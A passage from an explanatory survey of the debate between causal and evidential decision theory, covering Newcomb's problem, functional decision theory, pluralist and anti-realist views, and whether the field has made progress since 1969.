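- Left hand: 0.5 × $100 = $50

Wherever the money is, the agent gets $5 more by pointing to a given box with her right hand than by pointing to it with her left. Spencer nevertheless finds it clear that she may use her left hand. He keeps a weaker principle, that an agent must take an option if it beats *every* alternative in every state. This principle still requires two-boxing.

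The two verdicts have the surprising consequence that removing the black box changes which hand the agent may use. If she can point only to the white box, using her right hand is better than her only alternative, so she must use it. Spencer proves that no theory can deliver both verdicts if it scores each option without regard to the others, as CDT and EDT both do. Committed evidentialists and orthodox causalists will each reject one of the verdicts, but anyone who accepts both needs a theory that takes the other options into account when evaluating each one.

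### A theory from outside the universities

FDT did not grow out of this exchange of counterexamples. Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper partly because they were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why their account had struggled to gain traction among academics. He had recommended letting them revise the paper, but the journal rejected it. Differing aims may be part of the reason for the resistance. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* contrasts the philosophers' debate over the principle of rational choice with the question of which theory to build into a machine.

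The academic debate may still have neglected a line of reasoning that FDT captures. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They were thinking about the benefits of being committed to one-boxing. A survey that records only whether people take one box or two cannot distinguish them from evidentialists.

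The causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues have made functional decision theory (FDT) easier to compare with its rivals, but FDT's defenders still have no adequate account of logical supposition.

### Why the sides have not converged

Chalmers discusses, and leaves open, Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen's suggestion that human beings are not intelligent enough to answer the big philosophical questions. That is not an obvious explanation for this dispute, because the cases take only a paragraph to describe and the arithmetic is easy and agreed on by both sides. Neal instead blames the abstract way in which people have discussed the problem.

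Another possibility is that people are answering different questions. Gallow found that the contributors to a single book on Newcomb's problem used the name for different things. José Luis Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Joyce lists five conditions of his own. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the agent should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction. If she does, the two theories agree, so by Bermúdez's definition she doesn't face a Newcomb problem. Reuben Stern thinks the dispute is really about the nature of choice, and whether an agent can choose in a way nobody could have predicted.

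Gallow's reply to Stern is convincing. An evidentialist cares whether a choice is predictable, but a causalist will take both boxes either way, so settling that question would not settle their dispute. Chalmers makes the similar point that clearing up a verbal dispute often leaves a substantive disagreement. Joyce and Ahmed could agree on every detail of a case and still give different advice.

Bales argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* that neither CDT nor EDT is simply right, because what is rationally permissible is indeterminate. Each theory is one way of making the notion precise, just as we could set the cutoff for "tall" at either of two heights. This would explain why able people have stayed on both sides for so long. But the view has an awkward result when Death's victim can buy the coin. EDT requires him to buy it and CDT forbids it, so it would be indeterminate whether he should,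 yet many people find this case much clearer than Newcomb's problem.

Spencer's pluralism instead holds that each case has a determinate answer, but that rational agents don't always maximise the same quantity. He starts from a choice among three boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the others holds $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which. The $10 box is best, but she can't be guided by that, so she should maximise something that can guide her, and take the $9. Spencer proposes that on each occasion an agent should maximise the best quantity capable of guiding her. His theory is meant to recommend both two-boxing and the intuitive choice in unstable cases. If he is right, causalists and evidentialists have each generalised too far from cases that favour their own theories.

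There might also be no fact about which decision theory is better. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the debate to an argument over the best programming language. The post lists eight ways to make "better decision theory" precise, and argues that once we choose one, nothing is left to debate. In Newcomb's problem, for example, two-boxing would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, because the predictor could not have allowed for the miracle. But if we compare people who actually take one box with those who take both, the one-boxers do better.

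A commenter replied that people before modern chemistry could have said the same about materials, since they had several useful ways of classifying them and no reason to expect a single best one until somebody found it. Another commenter thought this comparison apt only if the aim is to build useful agents, which doesn't seem to be the aim of most of the debate. The anti-realist argument also doesn't address which of the eight questions should guide a person who is in front of the boxes and has to act. That may have no answer either, but listing the eight questions doesn't show that it has none.

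### Progress or stagnation?

There is a case that the debate has stagnated. A philosopher from 1981 would still recognise both camps and their main arguments. Causalists have spent decades repairing their theory, and each repair has met new counterexamples. Evidentialists tried to reach the causal verdict, then mostly went back to defending their own. Podgorski still describes the dispute as unsettled, and Neal, writing in August 2026, counts 57 years without a consensus. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) makes the same complaint about philosophy as a whole, which has produced more and more work without converging on the big questions. It also raises the worry that it is absurd to spend years on papers that very few people read.

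In 1969, people could not properly state the dispute between CDT and EDT. They had no formulation of CDT, knew of no cases in which it goes wrong, and did not know that a single set of axioms could serve both theories. Several arguments have since lost nearly all their support. Ahmed and Wells, who disagree about almost everything else in this dispute, both reject Arntzenius's baseball case against EDT. Few causalists would now tell an agent to act on her first guess about what she will do. Recent experiments have also undermined the old claim that any reasonable person would correct her Allais choices.

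| Date | Result | Convergence | Elimination | Precision | Common theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1981 | Formulation of CDT | No | The assumption that expected utility must conflict with dominance | Yes | No |
| 1981–1983 | Metatickles and ratifiability | No | None | Yes | No |
| 1999 | Joyce's shared axioms for CDT and EDT | No | The hope that such axioms favour one side | Yes | Yes |
| 2007 | Egan's cases | On the cases, partly | CDT without any revision, for some causalists | No | No |
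| 2008–2012 | Deliberational CDT | No | Reliance on one's first guess about oneself | Yes | No |
| 2004–2014 | Cooperation between programs | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2017 | FDT | No, it added a rival | None | Partly | No |
| 2019 | Spencer's proof about scoring options | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | Skalse's losing case for any theory | No | The demand that a theory never lose, if the case is fair | Yes | Yes |
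| 2026 | Proof about the best theory to impose on a population | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | New experiments on Independence | No | The claim that violations are nearly all mistakes | Partly | No |

Causal and evidential decision theorists have barely converged, and theorems have not changed this because each side can deny the premise that would make a theorem count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two recent results in favour of CDT. Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, and Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. Nielsen's result will not surprise an evidentialist who already pays to avoid looking at Wells's light. To be persuaded, she needs a reason to think that information is still worth having when she expects to use it badly by her current standards.

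The 2025 and 2026 work on tournaments, Independence and Sjölander's policy-maker has mostly added precision and removed overstatements, but none of it establishes how many boxes an individual should take in Newcomb's problem.

Neal is the exception in aiming at convergence. He extends his defence of CDT to the sequential "Newcomb insurance" variant, which Ahmed has used against CDT. He says that this variant could only arise with a predictor who simulates people's thoughts, and that CDT then leads to a sensible decision once one resolves some possible instability. He also places the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote closer to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where he hopes causal intuitions apply more clearly. If he is right about why the debate stalled, one-boxers who work through his realistic cases should start to change their minds, but nobody has yet tested whether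 they do.
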